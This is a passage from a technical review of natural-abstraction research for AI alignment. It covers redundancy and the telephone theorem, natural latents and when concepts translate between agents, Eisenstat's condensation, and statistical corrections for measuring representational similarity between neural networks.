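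Wentworth connected this definition to redundancy by choosing *Λ* to be all the trees except one. Once those trees are known, only one tree is unknown, so no dependence between trees remains. The collection is therefore a valid latent and must contain everything in *Λ\**. The same is true whichever tree we leave out, so we can recover *Λ\** after discarding any one tree, which means that *Λ\** survives resampling.

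A minimal latent often doesn't exist. For the coin with an unreliable record, *Λ\** would have to contain only information that both the coin and the record reveal perfectly. No such information exists, so *Λ\** would have to be empty, but an empty latent can't make the coin and the record independent, because they are related. Wentworth weakened the condition for infinite systems, so that any finite group of variables need only be nearly independent of all but finitely many others. This also allows two oaks to resemble each other more than the general concept of a tree explains.

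Wentworth considered the agreement between these three definitions one of his main pieces of mathematical evidence. Of the three, Chan and colleagues could fully prove only the telephone theorem. The arguments that redundant information contains the telephone summaries and the minimal latent remained sketches. Wentworth had warned that his proofs about resampling probably contained subtle errors, though he expected the results to hold. The agreement is suggestive, but too much of it is unproven for it to be strong evidence.

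### The failed proof

Wentworth also wanted to compute abstractions, which required them to have a simple statistical form. Even when an abstraction consists of a few numbers, the distribution of the low-level details given those numbers may be very complicated. He hoped to show that this distribution belongs to the exponential family, a class that includes the normal distribution and many of the distributions physicists use for gases.

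His starting point was a theorem from the 1930s, named after Koopman, Pitman and Darmois. Suppose a statistician has a million independent measurements from a normal distribution with unknown mean and variance. The sample mean and sample variance contain everything the data reveal about these two unknowns, so she can throw the measurements away. By the theorem, a summary whose size stays fixed as the data grow exists only if the distribution has the form

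*P(x₁, …, xₙ | θ)* = (1/*Z(θ)*) · exp(*f(θ)* · Σ *g(xᵢ)*) · Π *h(xᵢ)*

Here *θ* stands for the unknowns, and *Z(θ)* makes the probabilities add up to one. The data affect the estimate only through the sum of *g(xᵢ)*, which for a normal distribution is the sum of the measurements and the sum of their squares. The theorem applies only when the range of possible values does not depend on *θ*. Without this condition, a uniform distribution between zero and an unknown maximum would be a counterexample, because the largest observation alone is a sufficient summary.

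Wentworth generalised the theorem to variables that are not independent, as long as each interacts directly with only a few neighbours. Some variables may then not follow the exponential form, but if each has at most *k* neighbours and the summary consists of *D* numbers, there are fewer than *k*²*D* exceptions. With six neighbours and ten numbers, that is fewer than 360 variables, even in a system of a million. Chan and colleagues wrote out a proof of this result too, though some technical conditions still need to be clarified.

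In *Maxent and Abstractions* (2022), Wentworth tried to apply the generalised theorem to resampling. The starting state served as the unknowns, the final state as the data, and the conserved information as the summary. If this had worked, researchers could have stored an abstraction as a short list of functions and numbers rather than as an entire distribution. The argument required the conserved information to be small and the final state, given the starting state, to keep the original system's pattern of local interactions.

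The proof of this second requirement was wrong. Wentworth told the reviewers this and said that he had no other evidence for the result in that form and thought there was an 80% chance that the whole statement was false. The faulty step appears to be the locality claim in *Abstractions as Redundant Information*, which he had also used to argue that distant parts of a system are independent once we know the conserved information. If so, his proof of that independence fails too. The reviewers' sketch of why redundant information contains the telephone summaries does not use this step.

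*Maxent and Abstractions* also contains a less formal argument. Each further layer in a telephone chain mixes probabilities, which cannot lower their entropy, so the distribution should approach the highest entropy that the conserved quantities allow. Such distributions have the exponential form. Wentworth checked the result by computer on small systems but called the argument hand-wavy.

A later post, *KPD is a weak obstruction*, disputes the idea that compact summaries require the exponential form. It constructs models in which the order of the data doesn't matter and a fixed-size summary is sufficient, but the probabilities follow power laws. The data points in these models are not independent, and in general each one depends directly on all the others. Wentworth's generalisation covers only systems with sparse interactions, so the two results are compatible, but the post shows how much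 the generalisation depends on that restriction.

Without the simple form, computing abstractions was still difficult. In 2022 Wentworth reported that he and Jeffery Andrade had tried to compute them in the Game of Life, a simulation of cells that switch on and off, and had basically failed. A more local version of the calculation worked quite well on a network that generates images. He had not written up either experiment.

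### Dependence on the choice of variables

All three definitions start from a system that someone has already divided into variables, and the choice of variables can change which information is redundant. Chan and colleagues give the example of two particles on a line that are always on the same side of the origin. If we resample one particle's position given the other's, it stays on the same side, so the side is redundant information. But we could also describe the particles by their centre of mass and their separation. In a symmetric arrangement, we can't infer the side from the separation, so resampling the centre of mass given the separation can move both particles across the origin. Under this description, the side is no longer redundant information.

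Wentworth replied that the local structure of physics strongly favours some divisions over others. Variables that mix the states of five distant patches of space make little sense, and an evolving animal wouldn't normally sense the world that way. He argued that the remaining freedom in how to describe each patch does not affect the abstractions. A physicist in the same discussion, who works on defining branches of the quantum wavefunction, said that his field faces a similar problem and also relies on spatial locality to solve it.

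Jenner was not convinced, because describing many particles by their centre of mass and their distances from it seems reasonable, yet it mixes all of their positions. Many small local changes of description, applied to overlapping neighbourhoods, can also add up to one change that involves a great many variables. Jenner is right that locality alone doesn't yet pick out a description. It excludes many strange ones, but Wentworth would need to explain why it also excludes descriptions that physicists find useful.

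Everyday concepts raise the same problem. If each variable in a resampling process represents a pencil, the process may well preserve the fact that pencils have a graphite core inside wood. But a commenter on *Abstractions as Redundant Information* observed that whoever chose those variables had already divided the world into pencils. Another commenter mentioned "it is nighttime" and "illegal", which are useful for prediction but have no obvious location.

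### Infinite limits

In the telephone theorem, information either passes on almost perfectly or eventually disappears. But many useful concepts are relevant only over moderate distances. The reviewers' example is a gear whose speed matters to someone a few feet away but has no detectable effect in another galaxy.

Suppose the first bit in the two-bit example, which never flipped before, now flips with a probability of one in a million at each step. After a thousand steps, it still carries about 0.99 bits of information about its starting value, so for most purposes it is an excellent summary. But its information in the infinite limit is zero, the same as for the bit that flips 10% of the time, so the limit can't distinguish a concept that is useful for a thousand steps from one that is useful for three.

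Wentworth agreed completely with this objection and said that he had been working on finite systems for months, later adding that they had turned out to be harder than he expected. The reviewers sketch one idea from this work, which concerns the information that many variables share about a single target. Suppose the target has 20 bits of entropy, and we remove a thousand variables one by one, always choosing the one whose removal loses the most information about the target. The total loss cannot exceed 20 bits, so at some point removing any one of the remaining variables loses at most 0.02 bits. What those variables reveal about the target is then almost fully redundant. The reviewers hypothesize that interesting abstractions can be found at such plateaus, but nobody has shown that they correspond to concepts people use.

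### The cost of decoding

Mutual information measures how much a reasoner with unlimited computing power could learn about one variable from another. Cryptographers use functions that are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Chan and colleagues consider such a function *f* that never gives two inputs the same output. *f(X)* determines *X* completely, so their mutual information is as high as it can be, but in practice someone who sees only *f(X)* learns nothing useful about *X*.

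Two AI systems could therefore contain the same information about trees, yet neither could use the other's version. This matters for alignment because the hope is that people will be able to find a familiar concept inside an AI with reasonable effort. The reviewers mention existing forms of information theory that account for computing limits, but they expect that applying them here could require major changes. Wentworth agreed with this objection too and said that encoding had been his main subject for the previous month. As of his 2025 update, he had still not solved the problem.

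Wentworth changed the foundations of the theory in *The Lightcone Theorem* (2023), where he wrote that the telephone theorem had been the main basis of his work for about a year and a half and proposed a replacement. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* (2024) uses resampling again, to find latents that nobody has specified in advance, but this time all the variables are redrawn once, simultaneously. Wentworth and Lorell's 2025 paper starts from two agents that make the same predictions and asks when one agent's latents must be a function of the other's. This question can be posed without an infinite chain or endless resampling, but the function can still be as hard to compute as the inverse of *f*.

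## Natural latents and when concepts can be translated

Wentworth and Lorell consider two agents, Alice and Bob, each with a probabilistic model of two observables, *X₁* and *X₂*. Alice and Bob agree on the probability of every combination of values, but Alice explains the observables with one latent, *Λᴬ*, and Bob uses another, *Λᴮ*, which may be very different. A translation is a function that takes Bob's latent and returns Alice's. Alice doesn't know which latent Bob uses, so she wants a condition on her own latent that guarantees a translation exists whatever his is. In the case that matters for alignment, Alice is a person with a concept of a tree and Bob is an AI.

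The condition is that Alice's latent is natural, which means that it satisfies both mediation and redundancy.

### Mediation and redundancy

Suppose a dealer flips a fair coin to choose either the 26 red cards or the 26 black cards of a pack. He draws a card from the chosen half, shows it, puts it back, shuffles, and draws a second card. The two cards are the observables, and their colour is a natural latent.

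Mediation is the condition that the observables are independent of each other once we know the latent. The first card reveals the colour of the second, but someone who already knows that the dealer chose red learns nothing more about the second card from the first. In symbols, for every value *λ* of the latent,

*P(x₁, x₂ | λ)* = *P(x₁ | λ)* · *P(x₂ | λ)*

Redundancy is the condition that we can read off the latent from each observable alone. Either card shows the colour, so there are functions *f₁* and *f₂* with

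*Λ* = *f₁(X₁)* = *f₂(X₂)*

Real concepts rarely satisfy these conditions exactly, so we measure the shortfall in bits. The mediation error is *I(X₁; X₂ | Λ)*, the information that the observables still give about each other once we know the latent. The redundancy error is the larger of *H(Λ | X₁)* and *H(Λ | X₂)*, the uncertainty about the latent that remains after we see one observable. If the dealer keeps the first card instead of putting it back, the second card can't be the same one, and the mediation error rises from zero to log₂(26/25), about 0.06 bits. The colour is still a good approximate natural latent. When Wentworth and Lorell first presented this mathematics, they wrote that their earlier framework lacked a good way to handle approximation.

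Either condition is easy to satisfy alone. The exact identity of the first card is a mediator, but it can't be determined from the second card. A latent that always has the same value is redundant, because its value is known without looking at either card, but conditioning on it leaves the cards dependent on each other.

An exact natural latent exists only if the observables always agree on some property and are otherwise independent, as the cards are. This is rare outside games, and the interesting cases are approximate. Temperature, for example, is roughly a natural latent for two well-separated regions of a gas at equilibrium. Temperature readings from the two regions are almost the same, and once we know the temperature, the positions and speeds of the molecules in one region give almost no information about those in the other.

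### Why a mediator determines anything redundant

The main theorem states that if a latent *Λ* mediates between the observables, it determines any latent *Λ′* that is redundant across them.

To see why, fix the value of *Λ*. The observables are then independent, so *f₁(X₁)* and *f₂(X₂)* are independent too. But both equal *Λ′*, so they always equal each other. Two independent quantities are always equal only if neither varies. *Λ′* therefore has just one possible value for each value of *Λ*.

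Wentworth and Lorell prove the approximate version by manipulating diagrams and adding up the errors at each step. *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms*, a forum post about their paper, contains a shorter proof, which for two observables comes down to one inequality:

*H(Λ′ | Λ)* ≤ *I(X₁; X₂ | Λ)* + *H(Λ′ | X₁)* + *H(Λ′ | X₂)*

The left side is our uncertainty about *Λ′* once we know *Λ*. Seeing *X₁* would remove some of this uncertainty and leave at most *H(Λ′ | X₁)*. Because *X₂* nearly determines *Λ′*, it must also provide most of the information that *X₁* would add about *Λ′*, missing at most *H(Λ′ | X₂)*. The information that both observables provide counts towards *I(X₁; X₂ | Λ)*, the mediation error. If all three errors are small, *Λ* nearly determines *Λ′*.

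### The guarantee

If Alice's latent is natural, it is redundant. Bob's latent mediates by assumption, so it determines Alice's, and a translation exists. All Alice needs to know about Bob's latent is that it explains the dependence between the observables.

No weaker condition would be enough. Bob can use either card as his latent, because once we know one card, the other gives no further information about it. If Alice's latent must be a function of whatever Bob uses, it must therefore be a function of each card on its own, which is the redundancy condition. Under the theorem's assumptions, a translation is guaranteed to exist if and only if Alice's latent is natural.

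The guarantee works in one direction, and it requires the concept being translated to be a natural latent. If Bob's latent is the colour together with the identity of the first card, he can work out Alice's latent, but she can't work out his. A person who wants to find her own concept of a tree inside an AI therefore needs that concept to be natural, while most of the AI's other concepts may have no counterpart in her model. If both agents use natural latents over the same observables, each latent determines the other, and they differ only in labelling, as when Alice writes "red" and "black" where Bob writes 1 and 0.

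A natural latent is also the smallest mediator, since every other mediator contains its information, and the largest redundant latent, since it determines every other one. For these reasons, Wentworth and Lorell expect many kinds of learning system to use natural latents. A system that must pass its predictions through a narrow channel should keep the smallest mediator, and a system that must not depend on any single input should track what many inputs have in common. They offer this argument as intuition. The theorem applies to agents that already have suitable latents and doesn't show that training produces them.

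### Two batches of coin flips

The paper's worked example is a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Someone flips it 1,000 times and notes which side came up more often, then flips it another 1,000 times. The two batches are the observables. The bias mediates between them exactly, because the flips are independent once we know the bias. The majority side of the first batch is approximately redundant, because the first batch determines it completely and the second leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about it.

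Most of this uncertainty comes from coins that are close to fair. A thousand flips give the bias to within about 0.03, so the majority side is in real doubt only if the bias is between about 0.47 and 0.53. About 6% of coins are in this range, and each contributes up to one bit of uncertainty.

The theorem implies that the bias nearly determines the majority side. The paper's general bound is the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error, which gives 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. The longer inequality above gives 0.058 bits, because one of the two redundancy terms is zero. Both bounds are fairly close to the true figure of about 0.04 bits, which comes from a direct calculation that isn't in the paper.

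The result also applies to the two coin forecasters, one of whom had only a running tally and no concept of bias. Her tally at the end of the first batch contains everything in that batch that matters for the second, so it is a mediator. It therefore determines the majority side, as the bias nearly does. The concept "this coin favours heads" carries over from one forecaster to the other, but the exact bias does not.

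Neither quantity in this example is a good natural latent. A coin that favours heads could have a bias of 0.55 or 0.95, so even after we know the majority side, the batches share about 2.9 bits of information. The exact bias accounts for all the shared information, but no finite number of flips determines it. Rounding the bias more coarsely makes it easier to determine from a batch but leaves more of the dependence between batches unexplained. Longer batches don't remove this trade-off, because they also share finer details about the bias. Wentworth and Lorell informally call the bias of a die a natural latent between the first and second 500 rolls. As the number of rolls grows, however, the errors stay roughly constant in bits and become small only relative to the total information that the two halves share.

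### Two bits that nearly agree

Some observables, such as two fair bits that agree 90% of the time, have no good natural latent. This example is not from the paper, but its figures follow from the definitions. If the latent is the first bit, mediation is exact, but someone who sees only the second bit is still uncertain about the latent by *H*(0.1), or 0.47 bits. If the latent is a constant, redundancy is exact, but the mediation error is all the information the bits share, 1 − 0.47, or 0.53 bits.

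A hidden third bit does somewhat better. If each observable is a copy of it with an independent error rate of about 5.3%, the observables agree 90% of the time and mediation is exact. The redundancy error is still 0.30 bits, nearly a third of the hidden bit's entropy.

Translation can go wrong in the same case. If Alice uses the first bit as her latent and Bob uses the second, they make identical predictions and both latents mediate exactly. But Bob's latent leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about Alice's, and his best guess at the value of hers is wrong one time in ten.

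If the bits agree 99.9% of the time, the redundancy error of the first bit falls to about 0.01 bits, and that bit becomes a very good natural latent. The bit that flipped with a probability of one in a million per step is also a good natural latent between the start and the thousandth step, though not between the start and a much later step. It could not be identified as a useful summary using the telephone theorem.

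A translation with a small error in bits can still be unsafe. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents*, an earlier forum post, defines "approximately determined" as low remaining entropy and cautions that this may not imply any other sense of the phrase. Entropy is an average, so an error of 0.01 bits could mean slight doubt in every situation, or complete doubt about a yes-or-no question in 1% of them. A developer who wants an AI to protect trees would care a great deal about the difference, especially if the 1% were unusual situations in which the AI had the most freedom to act.

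### Stochastic and deterministic latents

The redundancy condition above requires each observable to determine the latent. Wentworth and Lorell originally used a weaker condition, which requires that each observable give almost no further information about the latent once the other is known (*I(Λ; X₂ | X₁)* and *I(Λ; X₁ | X₂)* are both close to zero). They call latents that satisfy mediation and this weaker condition stochastic natural latents, and latents that satisfy mediation and the stronger condition deterministic natural latents.

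To see the difference in the card example, suppose Bob's latent is the colour together with a private coin flip unrelated to the game. The cards carry no information about the flip, so once the first card is seen, the second adds no information about the latent, which therefore satisfies the weaker condition. But Alice can't reconstruct Bob's flip from her model. The awkward caveat in the first paper was that, for stochastic latents, the theorem guarantees only that Bob's latent contains whatever the observables reveal about Alice's, and even this requires an extra assumption that the two latents are independent.

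A reader of the proof described below suggested a more everyday example. The temperature of a bathroom affects whether the mirror fogs up and whether a person gets goosebumps. Suppose the mirror and the skin both change at about the same temperature. Then either one shows whether the room is above or below that temperature, and seeing the other adds almost nothing. The temperature itself is a stochastic natural latent, because neither observable determines its exact value. Whether the temperature is above or below the change point is a deterministic natural latent.

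In this case we can turn the stochastic latent into a deterministic one by dropping detail. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that something similar is always possible, even with approximation errors, and in April 2025 they offered $500 for a proof. If the conjecture were true, they could build the theory on deterministic latents, which translate cleanly, without losing any cases that stochastic latents covered. It would also be useful in practice, because researchers can find stochastic latents in data relatively easily by looking for three variables where each mediates between the other two.

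In August 2025 they posted their own proof, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, where ∃ means "there exists". They first replaced the latent with a randomly redrawn version that satisfied one of the conditions exactly. They then considered the latents of this kind for which no error could be reduced without increasing another. Any two values of such a latent that could occur with the same observation predicted the other observable identically, so the two values could be merged without loss. After all such mergers, each observation determined the latent's value.

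Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found an invalid step that broke the proof. Wentworth and Lorell had already published the September paper, and they added a note to its forum version saying that the supporting proof had a fatal flaw. The paper's two theorems are about deterministic latents from the start, so they do not depend on this proof. But without it, Wentworth and Lorell could no longer be sure that deterministic latents exist wherever stochastic ones do.

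Lorell recovered the result in August 2026, after about a month of work with frontier language models. The new proof is written in Lean, so a computer can check every step. It shows that, for any two observables with finitely many possible values, some deterministic latent has a total error at most *C* times that of the best stochastic latent. The total error is the mediation error plus the redundancy errors for both observables. Someone else had already stated the conjecture in Lean independently, and the new proof also proves that version, so the models are unlikely to have proved something slightly different from what Lorell wanted.

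The first value of *C* was 1,771. With a stochastic error of 0.01 bits, the deterministic error could be as high as 17.7 bits, so the bound was useless in practice. Other contributors have since brought the constant below 7, again with a proof in Lean, which lowers that limit to 0.07 bits. A separate computer calculation found a case in which the constant must be slightly above 2. One contributor posted a proof for any number of observables, with a bound that depends on how many there are.

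The theorem has to be about the total error. For the bits that agree 90% of the time, a latent that reveals the first bit 1% of the time and is otherwise blank has a mediation error of 0.526, compared with 0.531 for a constant, and a stochastic redundancy error of only about 0.005. But any deterministic latent with a mediation error as low as 0.526 has a redundancy error of at least 0.47 in total, about a hundred times as much. A random latent can reduce the mediation error slightly while adding little redundancy error, but a deterministic function of two bits has to separate some of the cases completely or not at all.

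The result is sound and repairs the gap in the 2025 argument, but it has no bearing on how common natural latents are in the world. A contributor who spent a lot of computing time on the proof said the problem wasn't especially important to the wider programme compared with many others.

### What the guarantee assumes

The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob give the observables exactly the same probabilities, though they can disagree about everything else. It can still tolerate small differences. A lemma in the appendix to Wentworth and Lorell implies that if Bob's probabilities differ slightly from Alice's, a latent that mediates exactly for him still mediates approximately for her. The added error is at most the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. This divergence can be infinite if Bob considers something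 impossible that Alice considers possible.

The assumption can fail when two agents understand something equally well but have different information about it. If Bob has glimpsed a red card, he no longer gives black a probability of one half, so his model differs from Alice's even though he understands the game just as she does. A capable AI will often know more than the person it works for. A forester and an AI might agree about how the shapes of two leaves on an oak are related, while the AI predicts the spread of a disease through the forest far better than she can. The theorem could then apply to her concept of an oak leaf but not to her concept of a healthy forest. This is unfortunate, because developers most need translations when an AI's model is better than their own.

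Both agents must also share at least one way of dividing the world into observables. The paper assumes that they do, and the choice of division matters a great deal. One roll of a die gives almost no information about its bias, so the bias is far from redundant across 1,000 single rolls, but it is much closer to redundant across two batches of 500. In a photograph of a red bicycle, most small patches of the frame show its colour, but if someone cuts the photograph so that the whole bicycle is in one half, the other half gives no information about its colour. The earlier objection about two particles on a line therefore still applies. Natural latents need only one suitable division, which is a weaker requirement than a correct description of everything, but the theory doesn't explain how agents come to share that division.

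Bob's latent must also explain all the dependence between the observables. If it leaves 0.2 bits unexplained, the bound on the translation error rises by 0.2 bits. A neural network doesn't come with a list of its latents, and a single feature would probably leave a lot of the dependence unexplained. A researcher could add more activations until together they explained nearly all of it. In the extreme, the collection would contain a complete copy of the first observable. Alice's latent would then be a function of that copy, since a redundant latent is by definition a function of each observable, but the researcher would learn nothing about how the network works. The guarantee is therefore most informative when Bob's latent explains the dependence and is still much smaller than the observables.

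Even then, the theorem guarantees only that the function exists. It may be impossible to compute in practice, and Bob may never use its output.

Wentworth and Lorell also apply the theorem to scientific theories, with the old theory in Alice's place and a future one in Bob's. If the old theory correctly predicts two parts of the world and describes them with a natural latent, every later theory that explains the same dependence between them must contain that latent in some form. Scientists could in principle check whether a concept meets this condition before a later theory exists. This result depends on the same three assumptions, and a new theory often changes which observables scientists consider worth predicting.

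### Condensation

A natural latent is a single quantity that all the observables share. Most knowledge has more parts. What we know about one oak, for example, includes facts about plants in general, facts about oaks, and details specific to that tree. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, published in 2025, deals with many latents and addresses when two agents must organise them in the same way.

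In his review *Condensation* (2025), Abram Demski explains the idea using the example of an information desk. The clerks answer questions from a set of notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. A visitor asks several questions at once, and the clerk fetches every notebook with a matching tag. The aim is to keep the pile small. Suppose one question is about fluid mechanics and another is about population dynamics, and both answers require differential equations. If the notebook for each question explains differential equations, a visitor who asks both gets the explanation twice. A separate notebook on differential equations, tagged with both questions, avoids this.

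Ordinary data compression instead aims to make the total amount of text as small as possible, but the clerk may have to unpack all of it to answer one question. Demski returns to this contrast in *Condensation and relevance* (2026), where he uses "local relevance" to mean that small parts of the information can answer typical questions.

In the mathematical version, the questions become given variables *X₁*, …, *Xₙ* and the notebooks become latents. Each latent has a scope, the set of given variables that it helps to determine, and the latents whose scopes include *Xᵢ* must together determine *Xᵢ* completely. For any group *A* of given variables, the score is the total entropy of all latents whose scopes overlap *A*. Eisenstat prefers a version called the conditioned score, which counts only the entropy that remains in each latent once we know the latents with wider scopes that contain its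 own, because a clerk who fetches the specialised notebook always has the general one too.

The score can't be lower than *H(X_A)*, the entropy of the group, since the latents have to determine everything in the group. If the conditioned score equals this minimum for every group, the condensation is perfect.

*Elementary condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) works through a small example. A fair coin flip determines the topic, animals or tools. Each of three words is then "cat" or "dog" if the topic is animals, and "hammer" or "saw" if it is tools, with equal probability. Each word carries two bits, one of which is the topic. We could store each word separately, store the topic once for all three words, or mistakenly store it once for only words 2 and 3, so that word 1 needs its own copy. The table gives the number of bits we have to read in each case.

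| Question | Minimum | Words stored separately | Topic stored for all three words | Topic stored for words 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Words 1 and 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Words 2 and 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| All three words | 4 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

Only the arrangement that stores the topic for all three words reaches the minimum every time. Visitors must be able to ask several questions at once, because if they asked about one word at a time, all three arrangements would score equally well and storing the topic as a separate concept would have no advantage.

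### When condensations must match

Eisenstat proved that two perfect condensations of the same variables must correspond. For any scope, the latents in one condensation whose scopes equal or contain it together completely determine the matching latents in the other, and vice versa. In the example, every perfect condensation must store exactly the topic for all three words, though the labels may differ.

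The collections have to match, but the individual latents in them don't. One learner might record each word with a bit that is 0 for "cat" or "hammer" and 1 for "dog" or "saw". Another might use 0 for "cat" or "saw" and 1 for "dog" or "hammer". Either bit identifies the word once the learner knows the topic, but without the topic, one learner's bit gives no information about the other's. Two people could therefore agree completely about a subject even though some of their detailed concepts couldn't be translated on their own.

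A natural latent is a special case of a condensation. If *Λ* is natural over a set of observables, we can give it a scope that covers all of them and store each observable's remaining detail separately. In the example, the topic is a natural latent of the three words because the words are independent given the topic and each word reveals it. Condensation also includes latents with narrower scopes, down to a single observable, which the theory of natural latents leaves out. But the correspondence holds only if both systems score well, whereas Alice's natural latent is a function of any mediator Bob uses, even an inefficient one.

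Demski reports that Eisenstat also has a philosophical objection to Wentworth's theory, which he considers too objective because it suggests there is one correct way to represent the world. Eisenstat would rather explain agreement between minds without assuming this. Demski points out that the mathematics of condensation does not yet reflect this view, since it also singles out a correct set of latents, up to relabelling, whenever a perfect condensation exists.

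Often no perfect condensation exists. One example is two independent fair bits and a third that records whether they differ. Any two of the three are independent, so a perfect condensation can store nothing for two variables jointly. It would have to store three separate bits, and a question about all three variables would then require three bits when the minimum is two. Demski says that even an approximately perfect condensation may be impossible because of this kind of dependence, which appears only when we consider several variables together.

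Perfect condensation also requires each latent to be readable from any single variable in its scope, which is as strict as redundancy. In *Research directions in condensation* (2026), Eisenstat describes a looser condition, which requires only that each latent be recoverable from enough of the variables in its scope. His example is a bag of dice with unknown biases, where each observation is the sum of two rolls from different dice. One sum reveals very little about either die, but many sums involving the same die reveal its bias. If the scopes of different latents overlap so little that they can't be confused, the latents of two such condensations match one to one. If the scopes are more alike, each latent in one condensation is still a function of a few latents in the other. Eisenstat writes that these results are provable but have no good reference yet, and that he would like less artificial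 examples.

Eisenstat illustrates the difficulty with a tree. A condensation of a visual scene might have one latent for the tree's rough position and outline, and narrower latents for its branches. The theorem works well if we can infer the outline even when any one branch is hidden. This is reasonable for twigs, but if a branch makes up a third of the tree, we need to see it to know the outline, and the two latents are no longer clearly separate. Many ordinary objects have parts at every scale between the whole and the smallest detail. For these, Eisenstat suggests that the right result may be the weaker one, in which each concept corresponds to a small group of another agent's concepts. That would still be useful for translation, but a developer could no longer expect to find a single feature for "tree".

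Condensation shares some of the limits of natural latents. It does not account for the computation needed to answer questions from the notebooks, and both agents must start from the same given variables. Demski also finds the rule about fetching every notebook with a matching tag artificial. If a clerk could choose freely what to fetch, the best plan would be to write a separate compressed answer to each possible combination of questions, and there would be no shared concepts. He suggests that shared concepts might reappear in a theory that also penalised storage.

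### First tests of condensation on language models

Eisenstat's paper gives no method for finding a good condensation, so Kirchner tested the score on latents taken from small language models, the largest being GPT-2 small. One set came from a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activations into many features, only a few of them active at a time. Another came from principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions in which the activations vary most. A third consisted of random directions. Kirchner turned each feature into a yes-or-no latent whose scope was the word positions it shared information with.

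On artificial data with seven known shared concepts, the sparse autoencoder got 86% of the way to the score of the true concepts. It also did best on the opening words of children's stories, where its top feature responded to "once upon a time there was a". But principal component analysis did best when the shared concept was which of 50 words had appeared first in a list. The autoencoder used up its few latents on individual words, each of which came up only 2% of the time, while the broader directions found by principal component analysis covered the whole list roughly. The results depend on about a dozen choices in the procedure, though the ranking of the methods did not change under those that Kirchner varied.

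These experiments show that the score can distinguish good decompositions from poor ones on simple data. They don't test whether two good condensations agree, which Kirchner calls the biggest gap in the work. A direct test would be to train two sparse autoencoders from different random starting points and compare the concepts and scopes they find.

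## Whether different models come to represent the world alike

Researchers can't apply Wentworth and Lorell's theorem directly to a network without a list of its latents. Machine-learning researchers have mostly studied the simpler question of whether two networks given the same inputs represent the same ones as similar to each other. If networks with different designs and training agree more as they become more capable, that is some evidence for universality, the claim that most cognitive systems learn similar abstractions.

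### Global and local scores

Researchers can compare two networks by how each relates the same inputs to one another. They can't compare them unit by unit, because unit 7 in one network doesn't correspond to unit 7 in the other, and the networks may not even have the same number of units. Suppose two networks process photographs of an oak, a pine and a bus. If both give the oak and the pine similar activations and the bus very different ones, they represent the three photographs in a similar way, even if their units differ.

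Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, is a global score, because it uses the relationships between all pairs of inputs. For each network, the researcher subtracts the average activations and then fills in a table *K* with a row and a column for every input. Each cell contains the inner product of two inputs' activations, which is large when the two point in the same direction. The score compares the two tables cell by cell:

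CKA = ⟨*K_A*, *K_B*⟩ / (‖*K_A*‖ · ‖*K_B*‖)

The numerator multiplies matching cells and adds up the results, and the denominator scales the score to between 0 and 1. Rotating one network's activations, or multiplying them all by the same number, leaves the score unchanged.

Nearest-neighbour overlap is a local score. For each input, the researcher lists the *k* inputs with the closest representations in each network and calculates the share that appears in both lists. If *k* = 10 and the two lists for the photograph of the oak have three photographs in common, it scores 0.3. The final score is the average over all inputs.

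Neighbour overlap does not measure how far away the neighbours are. If one network stretches large distances more than small ones but keeps them in the same order, each point's list of nearest neighbours stays the same. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) prove in *From Plato to Aristotle* that CKA can come close to zero in such a case.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In 2024 Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola proposed that neural networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's theory of Ideas. Under the hypothesis, networks converge despite having different architectures, training data and objectives, even when one processes images and another processes text.

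Huh and colleagues drew their main evidence from 1,024 pictures with captions. They ran the pictures through a vision network and the captions through a language model, then measured how often the same items were nearest neighbours in both models' representations. The overlap was slightly higher for more capable language models, even though these had only ever processed text.

The result was less clear for CKA. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) points out that Huh and colleagues themselves called the trend in that score very weak.

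### Why large networks score high by chance

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two reasons why larger networks can look more alike even when they are not.

The CKA score that two unrelated layers get by chance depends partly on their width, the number of units in each. If the layers have *d_x* and *d_y* units that all vary independently with a variance of one, the true covariance between a unit in one layer and a unit in the other is zero. In a sample of *n* inputs, though, the measured covariance will be slightly above or below zero. CKA adds up the squares of these covariances, so the positive and negative ones don't cancel, and their expected total is *d_x* · *d_y* / (*n* − 1). After scaling, the chance level of CKA for two layers of *d* units each grows roughly in proportion to *d*/*n*.

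Shi and colleagues give an exact formula for the chance score when the inputs are paired at random. It is the geometric mean of the two layers' effective dimensions, divided by *n* − 1, where *n* is the number of inputs. A layer's effective dimension is roughly the number of directions over which its activations spread. With 1,024 inputs, the chance score is 10/1023, or about 0.01, for two layers of effective dimension 10, and about 0.29 for two layers of effective dimension 300.

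The chance level of neighbour overlap doesn't depend on the networks' width. If two networks are unrelated, each of the oak's ten neighbours in one network is equally likely to be any of the other 1,023 inputs, so it is among the oak's ten neighbours in the other network with probability 10/1023. The expected overlap is therefore 10/1023, or just under 0.01.

The other reason is depth. Researchers don't know in advance which layers of two networks correspond, so they usually compare every pair of layers and report the highest score. Two 12-layer networks give 144 comparisons, and two 40-layer networks give 1,600. The highest chance score tends to rise with the number of comparisons, though slowly, at most with the square root of that number's logarithm.

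### The permutation correction

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues measure how high the score gets when the networks have nothing to agree about.

The researcher first computes the real score, such as the highest CKA over all pairs of layers. She then shuffles the captions, so that each picture is paired with a random caption, and computes the score again, using the same shuffle for every layer of the language model. Shuffling removes any real relationship between the pictures and the captions but keeps the layer widths and the number of comparisons the same.

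After, say, 200 shuffles, she sorts the 200 chance scores together with the real one and takes the 191st from the bottom as the threshold *τ*. If the two networks are unrelated, the real score exceeds this threshold at most 5% of the time. The corrected score is

*s_corrected* = max( (*s* − *τ*) / (1 − *τ*), 0 )

With a threshold of 0.30, a raw score of 0.50 becomes 0.29, a raw score of 0.25 becomes zero, and a perfect score of 1 stays at 1.

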